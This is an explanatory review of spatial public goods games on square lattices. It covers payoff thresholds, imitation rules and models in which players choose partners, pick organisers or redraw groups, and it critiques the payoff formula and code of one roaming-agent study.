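# Public goods games on lattices when players can change their interaction groups

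## Public goods games on a lattice with fixed groups

In a public goods game, each member of a group decides whether to pay into a common pool. The pool is then multiplied by a fixed factor and split equally among all members, including those who paid nothing. Economists run the game with real money. In the version that Hauert and Szabó describe in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Public Goods Games in Different Geometries* (2003), an experimenter gives four people 10 dollars each, doubles whatever they put into the pool and splits the total four ways. If all four put in everything, each ends up with 20 dollars. But each person gets back only 50 cents from every dollar they put in, so each does better by keeping the money, and if all four reason this way, the pool stays empty.

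In evolutionary game theory, players of the same game don't reason about their choices. Each follows a simple strategy, contributing or not contributing, and occasionally copies someone who has done better. Researchers study which strategy spreads. In a large population without structure, not contributing wins unless the pool grows a great deal. The result changes on a lattice, a regular grid where each player interacts only with those nearby, because contributors can form clusters and share mostly with one another. It is harder to say whether these clusters last when players can pick new partners, turn some down or move elsewhere, and simulations give different results depending on how players pick. All of those models start from the case of fixed groups.

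### Payoffs and the dilemma

A cooperator pays 1 into the pool. A defector pays nothing and still takes a share. Write G for the group size, n_C for the number of cooperators in the group, and r for the synergy factor, the number by which the pool grows before the players divide it. Then a cooperator earns

r·n_C/G − 1

and a defector earns

r·n_C/G.

In any group, each defector earns exactly 1 more than each cooperator. This gap alone doesn't make the game a dilemma, because a player who switches also changes n_C. A defector who starts cooperating contributes 1 and gets back an extra r/G, so their payoff changes by r/G − 1 (Guan, Wu and Wang 2007, *Effects of inhomogeneous activity of players and noise on cooperation*). When r < G, this is a loss whatever the others do. But each player earns r − 1 if everyone cooperates and nothing if everyone defects, so when r > 1 everyone would gain if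 they all contributed. The game is therefore a dilemma when 1 < r < G, as in the money example, where G = 4 and r = 2. When r > G, a player gains by contributing, although a defector in the same group still earns more.

### Neighbourhoods and overlapping groups

Most lattice models use a square grid with one player on every site. The edges wrap around, so the top row borders the bottom row and no player is on a boundary. In the von Neumann neighbourhood, each group has five members: a central player and the four nearest neighbours. The Moore neighbourhood adds the four diagonal neighbours, making a group of nine.

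Every player is the centre of one group and also belongs to the group around each neighbour. A player with four neighbours therefore plays five games per round, and a cooperator contributes 1 to each. The player's payoff is the sum over all five games. This is the standard set-up in Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues' review *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations* (2013). Some studies count only the game centred on the player, which changes the results considerably.

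Because the groups overlap, two players who are not neighbours can still meet in the same game. In *Cooperation in regular lattices*, Flores, Amaral and colleagues (2022) weight each player by the number of games shared with a central player. On the von Neumann lattice, the central player has weight 5, the four nearest players and the four diagonal ones each have weight 2, and the four players two steps away in a straight line each have weight 1. The central player's payoff therefore depends on thirteen sites, even though that player only copies one of the nearest four. The payoff is r/5 times the total weight of the cooperators on those sites, minus 5 if the central player cooperates.

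### Copying a neighbour

Strategies spread by imitation. A player x looks at a random neighbour y, compares the two total payoffs Π_x and Π_y, and copies y's strategy with probability

W = 1 / (1 + exp[(Π_x − Π_y)/κ]).

This is the Fermi rule, which takes its form from a function in statistical physics. The parameter κ is the noise. When κ is close to zero, x copies y only if y earned more, and when κ is very large, x copies y with probability close to one half whatever they earned. At κ = 0.5, a common choice, a player copies a neighbour who earned one unit more with probability 0.88 and a neighbour who earned one unit less with probability 0.12. At κ = 0.1, the probability of copying the neighbour who earned less falls to about 1 in 22,000.

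Szolnoki and Perc (2010), in *Reward and cooperation in the spatial public goods game*, describe the usual order of events. The program picks a player at random and adds up that player's payoff from all five games. It then picks one of the four neighbours and does the same, and one of the two copies the other with the Fermi probability. Papers differ on which of the two copies, but on a regular lattice this makes no difference. One Monte Carlo step consists of as many of these small steps as there are players, so each player gets one chance to change on average.

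This kind of updating is asynchronous, meaning that players change one at a time and each change affects the next comparison. Under synchronous updating, all players compare payoffs and switch at the same time. Perc and colleagues warn that synchronous updating can produce spurious results, especially when the noise is close to zero. Guan and colleagues tested both kinds of updating, counting only one game per player and setting κ = 0.1. Asynchronous updating left more cooperators at low r, while synchronous updating left more at high r.

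A run normally begins with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors placed at random. The grid has to be large and the run long; the 2013 review recommends 200 to 1,600 sites on a side and between ten thousand and a million Monte Carlo steps. In a small population, one strategy can die out by chance, and it never comes back because players only copy their neighbors.

### A straight border between cooperators and defectors

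Suppose cooperators fill the left half of the lattice and defectors the right half, with a straight border between them, and players interact in von Neumann groups of five. A cooperator at the border and the defector facing it each play five games. The table gives the number of cooperators in each game.

| Game centred on | Cooperators in the border cooperator's game | Cooperators in the border defector's game |
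|---|---|---|
| the player | 4 | 1 |
| the neighbour above | 4 | 1 |
| the neighbour below | 4 | 1 |
| the neighbour to the left | 5 | 4 |
| the neighbour to the right | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **18** | **7** |

Each cooperator in a game adds r/5 to the payoff of every player in it. The border cooperator contributes 1 to each of its five games and therefore earns 18r/5 − 5, while the border defector earns 7r/5. The cooperator earns more when r > 25/11, or about 2.27. At r = 3 the payoffs are 5.8 and 4.2, and with κ = 0.5 a defector that compares them switches to cooperation with probability 0.96. At this r, a player who contributes 1 to a game gets only 0.6 of it back. The border cooperator still earns more than the defector because most of its games consist mostly of cooperators, and most of the defector's do not.

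A cooperator alone among defectors gets none of that help. It earns r − 5 while each neighbouring defector earns 2r/5, so the cooperator does better only for r > 25/3, about 8.3. The difference between this threshold and the border cooperator's 2.27 shows how much a cooperator benefits from having cooperating neighbours, an advantage called spatial reciprocity. It also works in larger groups. In Moore groups of nine, the border cooperator earns 6r − 9 and the border defector 3r, so the cooperator does better for r > 3.

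Flores and colleagues tested how large a cluster of cooperators must be to survive among defectors on the von Neumann lattice, with r = 4 and almost no noise (κ = 0.001). Each run began with a single cluster built around one cooperator, and they did a thousand runs for each cluster size. Clusters of one to three cooperators always died out. The chance of survival then generally rose until the cluster filled all eight of the weight-two sites around the first cooperator, and adding more cooperators did not raise it further. Surviving clusters grew until cooperators made up about 54 per cent of the population, roughly the same share as in runs that began with a random half-and-half mixture. When only 10 per cent of the initial population were cooperators, scattered at random, large enough clusters hardly ever formed and cooperation disappeared. The thresholds in the literature therefore depend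 on starting with many cooperators.

### Why the simulated thresholds are higher

Populations in simulations need r well above 2.27, mainly because the border does not stay straight. Under the Fermi rule a cooperator sometimes copies a poorer defector. At r = 2.5 and κ = 0.5 the border cooperator earns 4 and the border defector 3.5, yet the cooperator still switches with probability 0.27 when it compares the two. The new defector has cooperators on three sides and earns 13r/5. The cooperators just above and below it have lost a contributor and drop to 16r/5 − 5, which is less than the new defector earns at any r below 25/3, so a gap of one site tends to widen along the border. The cooperator behind the new defector earns more than they do, 22r/5 − 5, and can win the site back once r exceeds 25/9, about 2.8. The outcome then depends on whether gaps widen or close more often.

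A gap that has widened ends in a step, where the border shifts sideways by one site. Szolnoki and Perc (2012), in *Conditional strategies and the evolution of cooperation in spatial public goods games*, worked out the payoffs there. The cooperator on the corner of the step earns 3r − 5 and the defector beside it earns 2r, so the cooperator earns less whenever r < 5. They treat this contact as the one that moves the border most, which gives r = 5 as a rough estimate of the threshold for survival. In their simulations at κ = 0.5, cooperators die out only at r = 3.748 and below. The estimate is too high partly because the same defector also touches a second cooperator, on the stretch of border behind the step, who earns 4r − 5 and does better than the defector when r > 2.5. For r between 2.5 and 5, the step can therefore travel along the border in either direction, and comparing a single pair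 of payoffs is not enough to predict which direction prevails.

The version with one game per player shows even more clearly that a straight border is a poor guide to the threshold. There a cooperator on the border earns 4r/5 − 1 and a defector earns r/5, so the cooperator earns more once r exceeds 5/3, a lower value than in the five-game version. But Flores and colleagues found that cooperators advance along straight edges much less often than defectors invade, and at very low noise cooperators on this lattice die out for r up to 5. The border still illustrates the mechanism and gives a value of r below which even a large, tidy block of cooperators loses ground.

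In *Group-size effects on the evolution of cooperation* (2011), Szolnoki and Perc started a simulation with five-player groups from a prepared pattern, using κ = 0.5 and r = 3.7, well above 2.27. The defectors' front advanced steadily until no cooperators remained.

### Thresholds measured on the square lattice

Cooperators survive alongside defectors once the synergy factor r exceeds a threshold, and they take over the whole lattice above a second, higher threshold. The values that later papers use as a benchmark go back to *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games* (Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó, 2009), which mapped the outcome for many combinations of r and noise κ. With von Neumann groups, all five games counted and κ = 0.5, cooperators survive above r = 3.74 and take over above r = 5.49 (Perc, Jordan and colleagues, 2017, *Statistical physics of human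 cooperation*).

An early model that counts only one game per player has a higher threshold for survival. Szabó and Hauert, in *Phase transitions and volunteering in spatial public goods games*, put it at 4.526 for noise κ = 0.1, with a charge of 0.1 for changing strategy. The 2011 group-size simulations, which have no such charge, give about 4.6 at the same noise.

| Study | Neighbourhood | Games counted | Noise | Cooperators survive above r = | Cooperators take over above r = |
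|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szolnoki and colleagues | von Neumann | five | κ = 0.5 | 3.74 | 5.49 |
| Szabó and Hauert | von Neumann | one | κ = 0.1 | 4.526 | – |
| Guan and colleagues | von Neumann | one | κ = 0.01 | 5 | 5 |
| Flores and colleagues | Moore | one | κ = 0.001 | 4.5 | 9 |
| Hauert and Szabó | von Neumann | average score | different rule | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| Hauert and Szabó | Moore | average score | different rule | 3.265 | 4.725 |

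Payoffs summed over five games are about five times as large as payoffs from one, so κ = 0.5 in the first row and κ = 0.1 in the second represent roughly the same amount of error. The difference between 3.74 and 4.526 therefore comes mostly from counting all the games. A cooperator who plays five games gets a return on five contributions, and the games centred deeper inside the cluster return the most. Hauert and Szabó's much lower values come from a different copying rule, under which players switch with a probability proportional to the payoff difference and never copy anyone who did worse. Thresholds from different models are hard to compare unless the copying rule, the noise and the number of games all match.

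The effect of noise depends on how many games are counted. With five games, the threshold for cooperators to survive falls steadily as κ approaches zero. Szolnoki and colleagues attribute this to the shared games, which link players who are not direct neighbours. With one game and r = 4.8, Guan and colleagues found no cooperators at κ = 0.01, and the largest share of them at an intermediate level of noise. The threshold also depends on how the links are arranged. Takiguchi and Nemoto (2026), in *Approximate master equations for the spatial public goods game*, find that on a random network where everyone has four neighbours and plays one game, cooperators survive without noise from r = 2.5, half the square lattice's value.

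### The well-mixed reference point

The other reference point is a well-mixed population, in which groups form at random and no clusters can exist. If a fraction x of the population cooperates, cooperators and defectors alike can expect (G − 1)x cooperators among the other members of their group. Their expected payoffs therefore differ only by the return on a cooperator's own contribution, r/G, minus the contribution itself. Cooperators have the higher payoff only when r > G, and because this condition does not depend on x, one strategy takes over completely.

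Flores and colleagues checked this by simulation, drawing new partners from the whole population at each step, and cooperators survived only for r > G. This result assumes that the two players who compare payoffs draw their groups separately. When they made each of the two a fixed member of the other's group and counted one game, the defector always had at least one cooperator to exploit, and cooperation died out at any r. Takiguchi and Nemoto's equation for an unstructured population has the same feature and leads to the same outcome.

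For groups of five, the well-mixed threshold is r = 5, which falls between the lattice's two benchmark values, 3.74 and 5.49. Between 3.74 and 5, cooperators survive on the fixed lattice, whereas random groups would eliminate them. Between 5 and 5.49, random groups would eliminate defectors, but on the lattice some survive next to the cooperators they exploit. Fixed neighbours therefore protect whichever strategy is at a disadvantage, though the protected range is much wider for cooperators.

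### Two ways in which groups can change

One way that models in which players can change the people they play with differ is in how the change happens. In some, a player stays on the same site and changes partners. For this case, *Cooperation in public goods game on square lattices* (Miszczak, 2025) distinguishes between the spatial neighbourhood, which contains the players near enough to choose from, and the interaction group, which contains those the player actually plays with. The two are the same when groups are fixed and include the full neighbourhood. In other models, a player moves to another site and plays with the neighbours there, which usually requires some empty sites.

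Models also differ in what triggers the change. Reselection can be random, regardless of payoffs or what other players do, or conditional on something such as a poor payoff, a partner's reputation or a neighbour's failure to contribute. Either kind can be combined with redrawing or moving. A player can swap partners at random or drop the defectors among them, and can wander about the lattice or leave a site because the neighbours there do not contribute.

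## Playing with only some of one's neighbours

A player can change the game without moving to another site by leaving out some neighbours. The groups become smaller, so a contributor gets back a larger share of each unit it contributes. If players also stop joining the games that their neighbours organise, they contribute less often and no longer share a pool with anyone two steps away. And if they choose partners by payoff or past behaviour, cooperators may share with one another more often than they would by chance. Most simulations mix these effects, so it helps to begin with a model simple enough to solve on paper.

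### A formula for partial groups

*When selection pays* (Han, Chen and Szolnoki, 2024) places players on a network where everyone has k neighbours. Each player organises games in groups of n, consisting of the player and n − 1 neighbours. If n = k + 1, the group includes the whole neighbourhood, as in the fixed-group models. With four neighbours and groups of three, a player can choose two partners in six ways and plays all six games, so each neighbour takes part equally often. A cooperator contributes 1 to each game. Only the games a player organises count towards that player's payoff.

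Strategies spread by death-birth updating. At each step a random player dies, and its neighbours compete to fill the empty site with a copy of one of them. A neighbour's chance of winning is proportional to its fitness, 1 − ω + ωP, where P is its total payoff and ω is the strength of selection. Han and colleagues study weak selection, where ω is close to zero and payoffs barely affect who wins. At ω = 0.001, a player who earned 6 beats a single rival who earned 2 with probability 0.501, whereas under the Fermi rule with κ = 0.5, a player copies a neighbour who earned 4 more with probability 0.9997.

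To work out which strategy spreads, they use a pair approximation, which tracks only the share of cooperators in the population and the probability that a cooperator's neighbour also cooperates. It assumes that players further away carry no extra information. Under weak selection, the probability that a cooperator's neighbour cooperates settles quickly, while the share of cooperators barely changes. If each player has k neighbours, the probability of cooperating is then 1/(k − 1) higher for a cooperator's neighbour than for a defector's. With four neighbours and equal numbers of both strategies, the two probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. This slight clustering arises because strategies are copied only between neighbours, whatever anyone earns.

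The threshold follows from comparing a cooperator and a defector who compete for the same empty site. Each has k − 1 other neighbours, and the cooperator can expect exactly one more cooperator among them than the defector can. Any given neighbour takes part in a fraction (n − 1)/k of a player's games and, if it cooperates, adds r/n to the payoff from each. Averaged over all games, the extra cooperator is therefore worth (n − 1)/k × r/n. Against this, the cooperator's own contribution costs 1 − r/n per game. The gain exceeds the cost when

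r > r* = kn/(k + n − 1).

Cooperators take over the population above r*, and defectors take over below it. For n = 2, the game is a prisoner's dilemma between pairs, and the formula reduces to the well-known rule that the benefit of cooperating divided by its cost must exceed the number of neighbours.

In the traditional game, players also join the full groups centred on their neighbours. Li, Broom and colleagues showed in 2016 that the threshold for this game is (k + 1)²/(k + 3), again for death-birth updating and weak selection. Han and colleagues prove that r* is always lower than this threshold. For players with four neighbours, the two formulas give the following values.

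| Games that count | Group size | Threshold r | Threshold r divided by group size |
|---|---|---|---|
| own full group and the neighbours' groups | 5 | 25/7 ≈ 3.57 | 0.71 |
| own full group only | 5 | 2.5 | 0.50 |
| own groups with three partners | 4 | 16/7 ≈ 2.29 | 0.57 |
| own groups with two partners | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| own groups with one partner | 2 | 1.6 | 0.80 |

Most of the reduction comes from dropping the neighbours' games, which lowers the threshold from 3.57 to 2.5 while players still include all their neighbours. Playing with two partners at a time then lowers it to 2.

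Even this second reduction does not come from better partners. In a group of three, a contributor gets back r/3 of each unit, compared with r/5 in a group of five, so the same r makes the dilemma milder. The last column of the table corrects for this by showing how much of each unit a contributor gets back at the threshold. In the full group, cooperation spreads once players recover half of what they contribute. With two partners they must recover two thirds, and with one partner four fifths, which is more than in the traditional game. By this measure, smaller groups make cooperation harder, because the one extra cooperator that a cooperator can expect nearby takes part in fewer of the games.

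With eight neighbours, the traditional threshold is 81/11, or about 7.36, and playing only in one's own full group lowers it to 4.5. Han and colleagues checked the formula for k = 8 and n = 5, where r* = 10/3, and found that cooperators took over at r = 3.34 and defectors at r = 3.33. They obtained these results by solving their own equation numerically, so the check confirms the algebra but can't reveal errors in the pair approximation. Simulating individual players could reveal such errors.

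### Why the formula does not predict Fermi-rule simulations

On the square lattice under the Fermi rule, dropping the neighbours' games makes it harder for cooperators to survive. They survive above r = 3.74 when all five games count, but need about 4.5 or more when only their own game counts, a version that Flores and colleagues call the focal public goods game. Under death-birth updating, dropping the neighbours' games instead lowers the threshold given by the formulas, from 3.57 to 2.5.

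This happens because, under death-birth updating, the players competing for an empty site are all its neighbours, and so all belong to the full group centred on it. A cooperator who contributed to that group's game raised every rival's payoff as much as its own, but bore the cost of its contribution alone. Leaving such games out removes this disadvantage for cooperators.

Under the Fermi rule, a player compares itself with a direct neighbour. When a cooperator and a defector are neighbours, this gives the defector one cooperating partner that the cooperator lacks, which exactly cancels the one extra cooperator that the cooperator can expect among its other neighbours. If selection is weak, cooperators have no advantage left to offset the cost of contributing, and they spread only when r > n, as in a well-mixed population. For the full group of five the threshold is r = 5, twice what the formula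 gives for death-birth updating.

Selection is strong in Fermi-rule simulations, so payoffs shape the pattern and cooperators form compact clusters much larger than chance would produce. This is why they can survive below r = 5. A cooperator who stops playing in its neighbours' games loses the high-payoff games deeper inside the cluster, along with the links to more distant players that Szolnoki and colleagues describe.

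The formula also does not allow for a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors, which is common on lattices. EvoLudo, a website with interactive simulations of evolutionary games, has a square-lattice example in which each group consists of a player and three of its four nearest neighbours, chosen at random. The population settles at roughly 65 per cent cooperators. The share is about the same on a hexagonal lattice, even though adjacent players there have two neighbours in common, compared with none on the square lattice.

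### Random partners on the lattice

In *Cooperation enhanced by the interaction diversity*, Shang, Sun and colleagues (2022) had each player play with only a random subset of its von Neumann or Moore neighbours, fixed for the whole run. According to Miszczak, who later extended the model, this diversity lowered the synergy factor that cooperators need to become dominant.

In Miszczak's version, a player can include a neighbour who has not included that player in return. The neighbour then takes part in the player's game and receives a share of the pool, but the player does not take part in the neighbour's game. Group sizes therefore vary, as does the number of games each player takes part in, which ranges from one to five on the von Neumann lattice.

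Miszczak reran the model with fixed subsets on a 64 × 64 lattice, with κ = 0.5 and synchronous updating. Cooperators became dominant above r ≈ 3.5 when players drew from the von Neumann neighbourhood and above r ≈ 4.75 when they drew from the Moore neighbourhood. The first value is lower than the 3.74 at which cooperators begin to survive in full von Neumann groups. Both values are approximate because the runs lasted only one or two thousand steps and the lattice was much smaller than the 200 × 200 that Perc and colleagues recommend.

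Part of the improvement must come from group size. A player who has drawn two partners organises a game for three, and at r = 3.5 a contributor to that game gets back 3.5/3, or about 1.17, for each unit contributed. With one partner, the return is 1.75. Players gain by contributing to these games whatever the others do, so the games aren't social dilemmas. The same is true of Moore groups with four or fewer members at r = 4.75. A comparison with fixed groups of the same average size would show how much of the improvement comes from the diversity itself.

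In *Unfixed-neighbor-mechanism promotes cooperation in evolutionary snowdrift game on lattice* (Hu and Liu, 2021), the number of partners changes from round to round. Miszczak reports that this also increased cooperation, under more than one copying rule. But the snowdrift game is more favourable to cooperators than the public goods game. In the snowdrift game, two drivers are blocked by snow, and each would rather let the other shovel but would shovel alone rather than stay stuck. Cooperating is therefore the best reply to a defector, whereas in a public goods game with r < G it never is. Miszczak's own extension lets some players, the roaming agents, redraw their groups during the run.

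In the lattice model of *Reputation and payoff integration through interaction diversity enhances cooperation* (2025), players draw partners at random from the von Neumann neighbourhood and consider a player's reputation as well as payoff when deciding whether to copy them. Cooperation became more common and more stable. Because reputation directly affects copying, this is weaker evidence that partner selection helps cooperation than the same gain would be in a model where players copy by payoff alone.

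### Limiting who may organise a game

In the models described so far, players leave out neighbours without regard to how they behave or what they earn. Another approach is to let only some players organise games. Everyone still joins any game that a neighbour organises, but a player who is not an organiser and has none among its neighbours plays no game and earns nothing.

*Social selection of game organizers promotes cooperation in spatial public goods games* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2015) compares random organisers with organisers chosen by payoff. In every round, a fraction f of the players organise games. The program picks them one after another, each time with a probability proportional to exp(µP), where P is a player's payoff from the previous round. At µ = 0 the choice is random. At µ = 1, a player who earned one unit more than another is 2.7 times as likely to be picked next, and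 at µ = 5 about 150 times as likely. Players then copy one another by the Fermi rule with κ = 0.1.

Random organisers (µ = 0) did not help cooperators, who survived only when both f and r were high, and the game was therefore close to the traditional one. A moderate preference for successful players helped them a lot. In example runs with r = 3.4 and a fifth of the players organising, cooperators died out within 50 steps at µ = 0 but took over the lattice within 1,000 steps at µ = 1.2. At µ = 5 they died out within 100 steps.

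Too strong a preference harms cooperation because the defectors who earn most are those right next to cooperators. At µ = 5, almost all of these defectors become organisers, and they surround the cooperating organisers and gradually eliminate them. At µ = 1.2, some of these defectors happen not to become organisers. This leaves gaps around the clusters of cooperating organisers, and defectors across a gap cannot exploit the cooperators because they share no game with them.

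The share of organisers matters too. At r = 3.6 and µ = 1, cooperators took over when a fifth of the players organised games but disappeared when four fifths did. Cooperators also took over when only 2 per cent organised, but after about 160,000 steps instead of 1,300. Players away from the organisers earn nothing, so they copy one another with probability one half, and the border between the strategies wanders at random until cooperators happen to fill the lattice. The lattice had only 50 × 50 sites, and on a larger one this would take much longer. For µ of 1 or more, every run ended with a single strategy, so the cooperation levels Liu and colleagues report are the fractions of runs that cooperators won.

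### Organising a game only with a good reputation

Yang and Wang's *Promoting cooperation by reputation-driven group formation* (2017) selects organisers by past cooperation, a more direct criterion than payoff. A player's reputation is the share of the last T steps in which they cooperated, and only players with a reputation of at least H may organise a game. Setting H = 0 restores the traditional game. Everyone starts with a perfect reputation. The lattice has 100 × 100 sites and von Neumann groups, and players copy one another synchronously by the Fermi rule with noise κ = 0.5.

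At r = 3, where defectors take over the traditional game, the share of cooperators rose with H for every memory length Yang and Wang tried. It was highest at H = 1, when a player must have cooperated in every remembered step. At r = 3.5 and T = 5, cooperators took over the lattice with H = 0.6, but with H = 0.2 their clusters stopped growing and defectors survived around them.

Yang and Wang attribute the difference to a protective layer. When H is high, a defector who switches to cooperation cannot organise games straight away. These new cooperators line the edges of the clusters, between the established cooperators and the defectors.

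The payoffs at a straight border show how well the layer works. Suppose r = 3, no defector may organise a game, and the column of cooperators along the border has just switched. A defector at the border has no organiser among its neighbours, so it plays no game and earns 0. The recent cooperator facing it plays one game, organised by the established cooperator behind it. All five members of that game cooperate, so the recent cooperator earns r − 1 = 2. If the defector compares these payoffs, it switches to cooperation with probability 0.98. The recent cooperator earns more than the defector at any r above 1, whereas in the traditional game a cooperator at a straight border earns more only when r is above 2.27.

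A low H weakens the protection in two ways. With H = 0.2 and T = 5, a player needs only one cooperative step out of five to organise a game. A recent cooperator can therefore organise one after a single step, which gives neighbouring defectors a pool to exploit. A long-standing cooperator who turns defector can also keep organising games for five steps. With H = 0.6, a recent cooperator must wait three steps, and a new defector loses the right to organise after three.

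A longer memory can make cooperation more or less common, depending on H. At H = 1 it helps, because players then need a longer unbroken record of cooperation. At H = 0.2 cooperation is most common with a memory of one step. At H = 0.6 the best length is two steps, because a player must have cooperated in both, whereas with three steps two acts of cooperation are enough. In each case cooperation is most common when H and T admit only players with an unbroken record and make that record as long as possible.

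Average payoffs rose with H along with cooperation, even though strict thresholds cancel many games. Yang and Wang contrast their model with an earlier one by Szolnoki and Chen, in which players needed a high enough payoff to organise a game. A very high payoff threshold prevented cooperators from taking over completely, while a very high reputation threshold does not. Liu and colleagues ran into a similar problem with payoffs, since a defector can get a high payoff by exploiting cooperators but can't keep a good reputation that way.

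### Paying into only one neighbour's game

Players can also be selective about where they contribute while remaining in all five games. *Blocking defector invasion by focusing on the most successful partner* (Szolnoki and Chen, 2020) introduced a rule of this kind. An ordinary cooperator contributes 1 to its own game and 1 to each neighbour's game. A selective cooperator also contributes 1 to its own game, but puts its other four units into the game of the neighbour with the highest payoff. It contributes nothing to the other three games but still receives a share from them.

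Both kinds of cooperator spend five units per round, so selective cooperators don't bring more money into the population. They also don't favour other cooperators. If their most successful neighbour is a defector, they put the four units into that defector's game. Szolnoki and Chen stress that players need no new information, because they already use payoffs to decide whom to copy. But selective investment is somewhat more demanding, since it requires the payoffs of all four neighbours, while copying requires only one at a time.

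On the von Neumann lattice with κ = 0.5, they first let every cooperator act selectively with probability α. At r ≈ 3.7, defectors took over when all cooperators spread their contributions evenly, but cooperators took over when α = 0.5. Cooperators did best at α = 1, where they won even at r = 3. The effect was much the same on a random network where everyone has four neighbours, so it doesn't depend on the lattice's regular layout.

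Szolnoki and Chen then made ordinary and selective cooperation separate strategies that players could copy. They started the lattice with solid blocks of each strategy at r = 3. Defectors and selective cooperators both spread into the ordinary cooperators' territory, and the defectors took most of it. Once the ordinary cooperators died out, the selective cooperators replaced the defectors and filled the lattice. Szolnoki and Chen attribute this to a blocking effect, in which concentrated investment hinders the spread of defection more than the spread of cooperation.

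In *Small fraction of selective cooperators can elevate general wellbeing significantly*, Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki (2021) made a fixed fraction of the players selective for the whole run. These players follow the selective rule whenever they cooperate, but they can switch to defection like anyone else. At r = 3.5, where defectors win the traditional game, cooperation rose with the fraction of selective players and reached its maximum at a fraction well below one.

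The positions of the selective players on the lattice explain why. When they made up 10 per cent of the population, ordinary cooperators survived only in small patches around them. At 40 per cent, the patches overlapped and cooperation spread over most of the lattice. Lee and colleagues link this change to the percolation threshold, the density at which randomly placed sites form one connected cluster across the lattice. This threshold is about 59 per cent if sites connect only to their four nearest neighbours, but about 41 per cent if they also connect to diagonal neighbours. The lower threshold fits the simulations better and makes sense here, because diagonal neighbours take part in the same games.

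The benefit depends on choosing the most successful neighbour. When Lee and colleagues had selective players put their four units into a random neighbour's game, the outcome was the same as in the traditional model. A random choice leaves the average contribution to each game unchanged, because a cooperating neighbour contributes four units a quarter of the time instead of one unit every time.

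## When some players redraw their groups at random

The roaming agents in Miszczak's model also choose at random, but their choices determine who takes part in a game and how many players share the pool. A roaming agent stays on its site and repeatedly draws a new interaction group, while everyone else keeps the group they drew at the start. The roaming share δ is the fraction of players who roam. At δ = 0 nobody redraws, so the model becomes Shang and colleagues' model with fixed random groups.

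Miszczak concludes that a few roaming agents lower the synergy factor that cooperators need, but too many raise it. The evidence is stronger for players who draw partners from the whole population than for those who draw only from their lattice neighbours.

### One round of the model

In *Public Goods Game with spatial diversity*, code that Miszczak posted in 2023 on Modeling Commons, a website for sharing simulations, each player draws an interaction group before the first round. On the von Neumann lattice, a player draws a number of partners from one to four, all equally likely, and then draws that many of its four neighbours. With the Moore neighbourhood, the number runs from one to eight. The program also makes each player a cooperator or a defector with equal probability, and a roaming agent with probability δ. Players can later change their strategy, but a roaming agent remains one.

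In each round, every player organises one game with its interaction group. A player's payoff is the sum of what it earns from that game and from the games of any players who have drawn it as a partner. Every player then picks one member of its interaction group at random and copies that member's strategy with the Fermi probability, at κ = 0.5. Finally, the roaming agents draw new groups, which can differ from their old ones in size and membership.

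Players don't evaluate anything in this last step, although Miszczak calls it re-evaluation. Suppose r = 3.5 and a roaming cooperator has one cooperating neighbour and three defecting ones. Its payoff from its own game is r − 1 = 2.5 if it has drawn only the cooperator, and r/2 − 1 = 0.75 if it has drawn only a defector. It is equally likely to redraw in both cases. If it redraws after drawing only the cooperator, it has a 1 in 16 chance of getting the same group again and a 1 in 4 chance of drawing all four neighbours, which lowers its payoff from that game to 2r/5 − 1 = 0.4.

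Players can't refuse to join another player's game either. If a roaming cooperator drops a defector from its own game but the defector has drawn it, the cooperator still plays and contributes in the defector's game. Redrawing therefore gives cooperators no way to avoid defectors. Miszczak compares roaming agents to people on LinkedIn who leave old groups for new ones, and to bumblebees that visit wildflowers one day and orchards the next. People and bumblebees usually have reasons for such changes. For the bumblebees, Miszczak mentions season, weather and availability, but the model includes no such factors.

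It is unclear how often roaming agents redraw. The article gives a probability of 1/2 after each round, so a group lasts two rounds on average. In the article's pseudocode, however, every roaming agent redraws in every round. The description on Modeling Commons also gives 1/2, but the redraw step in the code shows no random choice. At δ = 0.1, 5 per cent of all groups would change per round if the probability is 1/2, and 10 per cent if every roaming agent redraws. This uncertainty doesn't affect comparisons between values of δ within the study, but it makes those values harder to compare with mixing rates in other models.

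### The payoff formula and the code

The article's payoff formula, including in the version published in *Physica A* in 2026, divides a cooperator's cost by the group size. In a game with n members, of whom n_C cooperate, a cooperator would earn (r·n_C − 1)/n instead of the usual r·n_C/n − 1. A player who switched to cooperation would then gain (r − 1)/n, which is positive whenever r > 1, so the game would not be a social dilemma.

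The simulations almost certainly used the usual cost. The code on Modeling Commons subtracts a cooperator's full contribution of 1 from what it earns in each game, and the reported thresholds fit the usual cost much better. Apart from the scale of the payoffs, the formula in the article describes an ordinary game with a synergy factor n times as large. In groups of five, its r = 1.1 would correspond to an ordinary r of 5.5, at which cooperators take over the fixed lattice. This conversion is rough because the smaller payoffs make the noise relatively stronger, but cooperators should still dominate at an r not far above 1, whereas in Miszczak's runs they needed 3.5 or more.

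The formula also counts different games from those in the code. It adds up a player's payoffs from the games of the partners that player has drawn, but leaves out the player's own game. In the code, a player takes part in its own game and in the games of players who have drawn it. When everyone plays with their full neighbourhood, the two versions differ only in whether they include the player's own game. They differ more with random groups, because a player may draw a neighbour who has not drawn it.

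The code also has a problem, which is easiest to see in *Public Goods Game*, an earlier program by Miszczak on Modeling Commons in which groups are fixed. Players take turns, in random order, to decide whether to copy another player, and the program resets each player's income to zero right after its turn. In about half of comparisons, the other player has already had its turn, so its income is counted as zero. Suppose a defector that has earned 5 is compared with a cooperator that has earned 9. The defector should copy the cooperator with probability 0.9997, but if the program has already reset the cooperator's income, the probability falls to about 1 in 22,000.

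The code with roaming agents appears to do the same. The error makes players with positive incomes less likely to copy more successful partners. It also makes cooperators with negative incomes too likely to copy partners who earned even less. It is hard to tell which strategy gains overall.

It is also unclear whether the error affected the published results. The 2023 code has no setting for synchronous or asynchronous updating, so Miszczak must have used something besides that code to compare the two. Miszczak reports that the synchronous runs with δ = 0 reproduce Shang and colleagues' results, which offers some reassurance about the synchronous runs.

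### Roaming on the lattice

The baseline thresholds for fixed random groups on the 64 × 64 lattice are about r = 3.5 for von Neumann groups and 4.75 for Moore groups. Miszczak then varies δ from 0 to 1, using the Fermi rule with both kinds of updating and a second copying rule with asynchronous updating only.

Under the Fermi rule with synchronous updating, the share of cooperators varies with δ, but it is doubtful that roaming helps. Miszczak directly compared δ = 0, 0.1 and 0.4 in this setting, averaging over 50 runs, and found that roaming on the lattice had a negligible or harmful effect. The harm appears in Moore groups at δ = 0.4, where the share of cooperators rises more slowly with r than it does without roaming.

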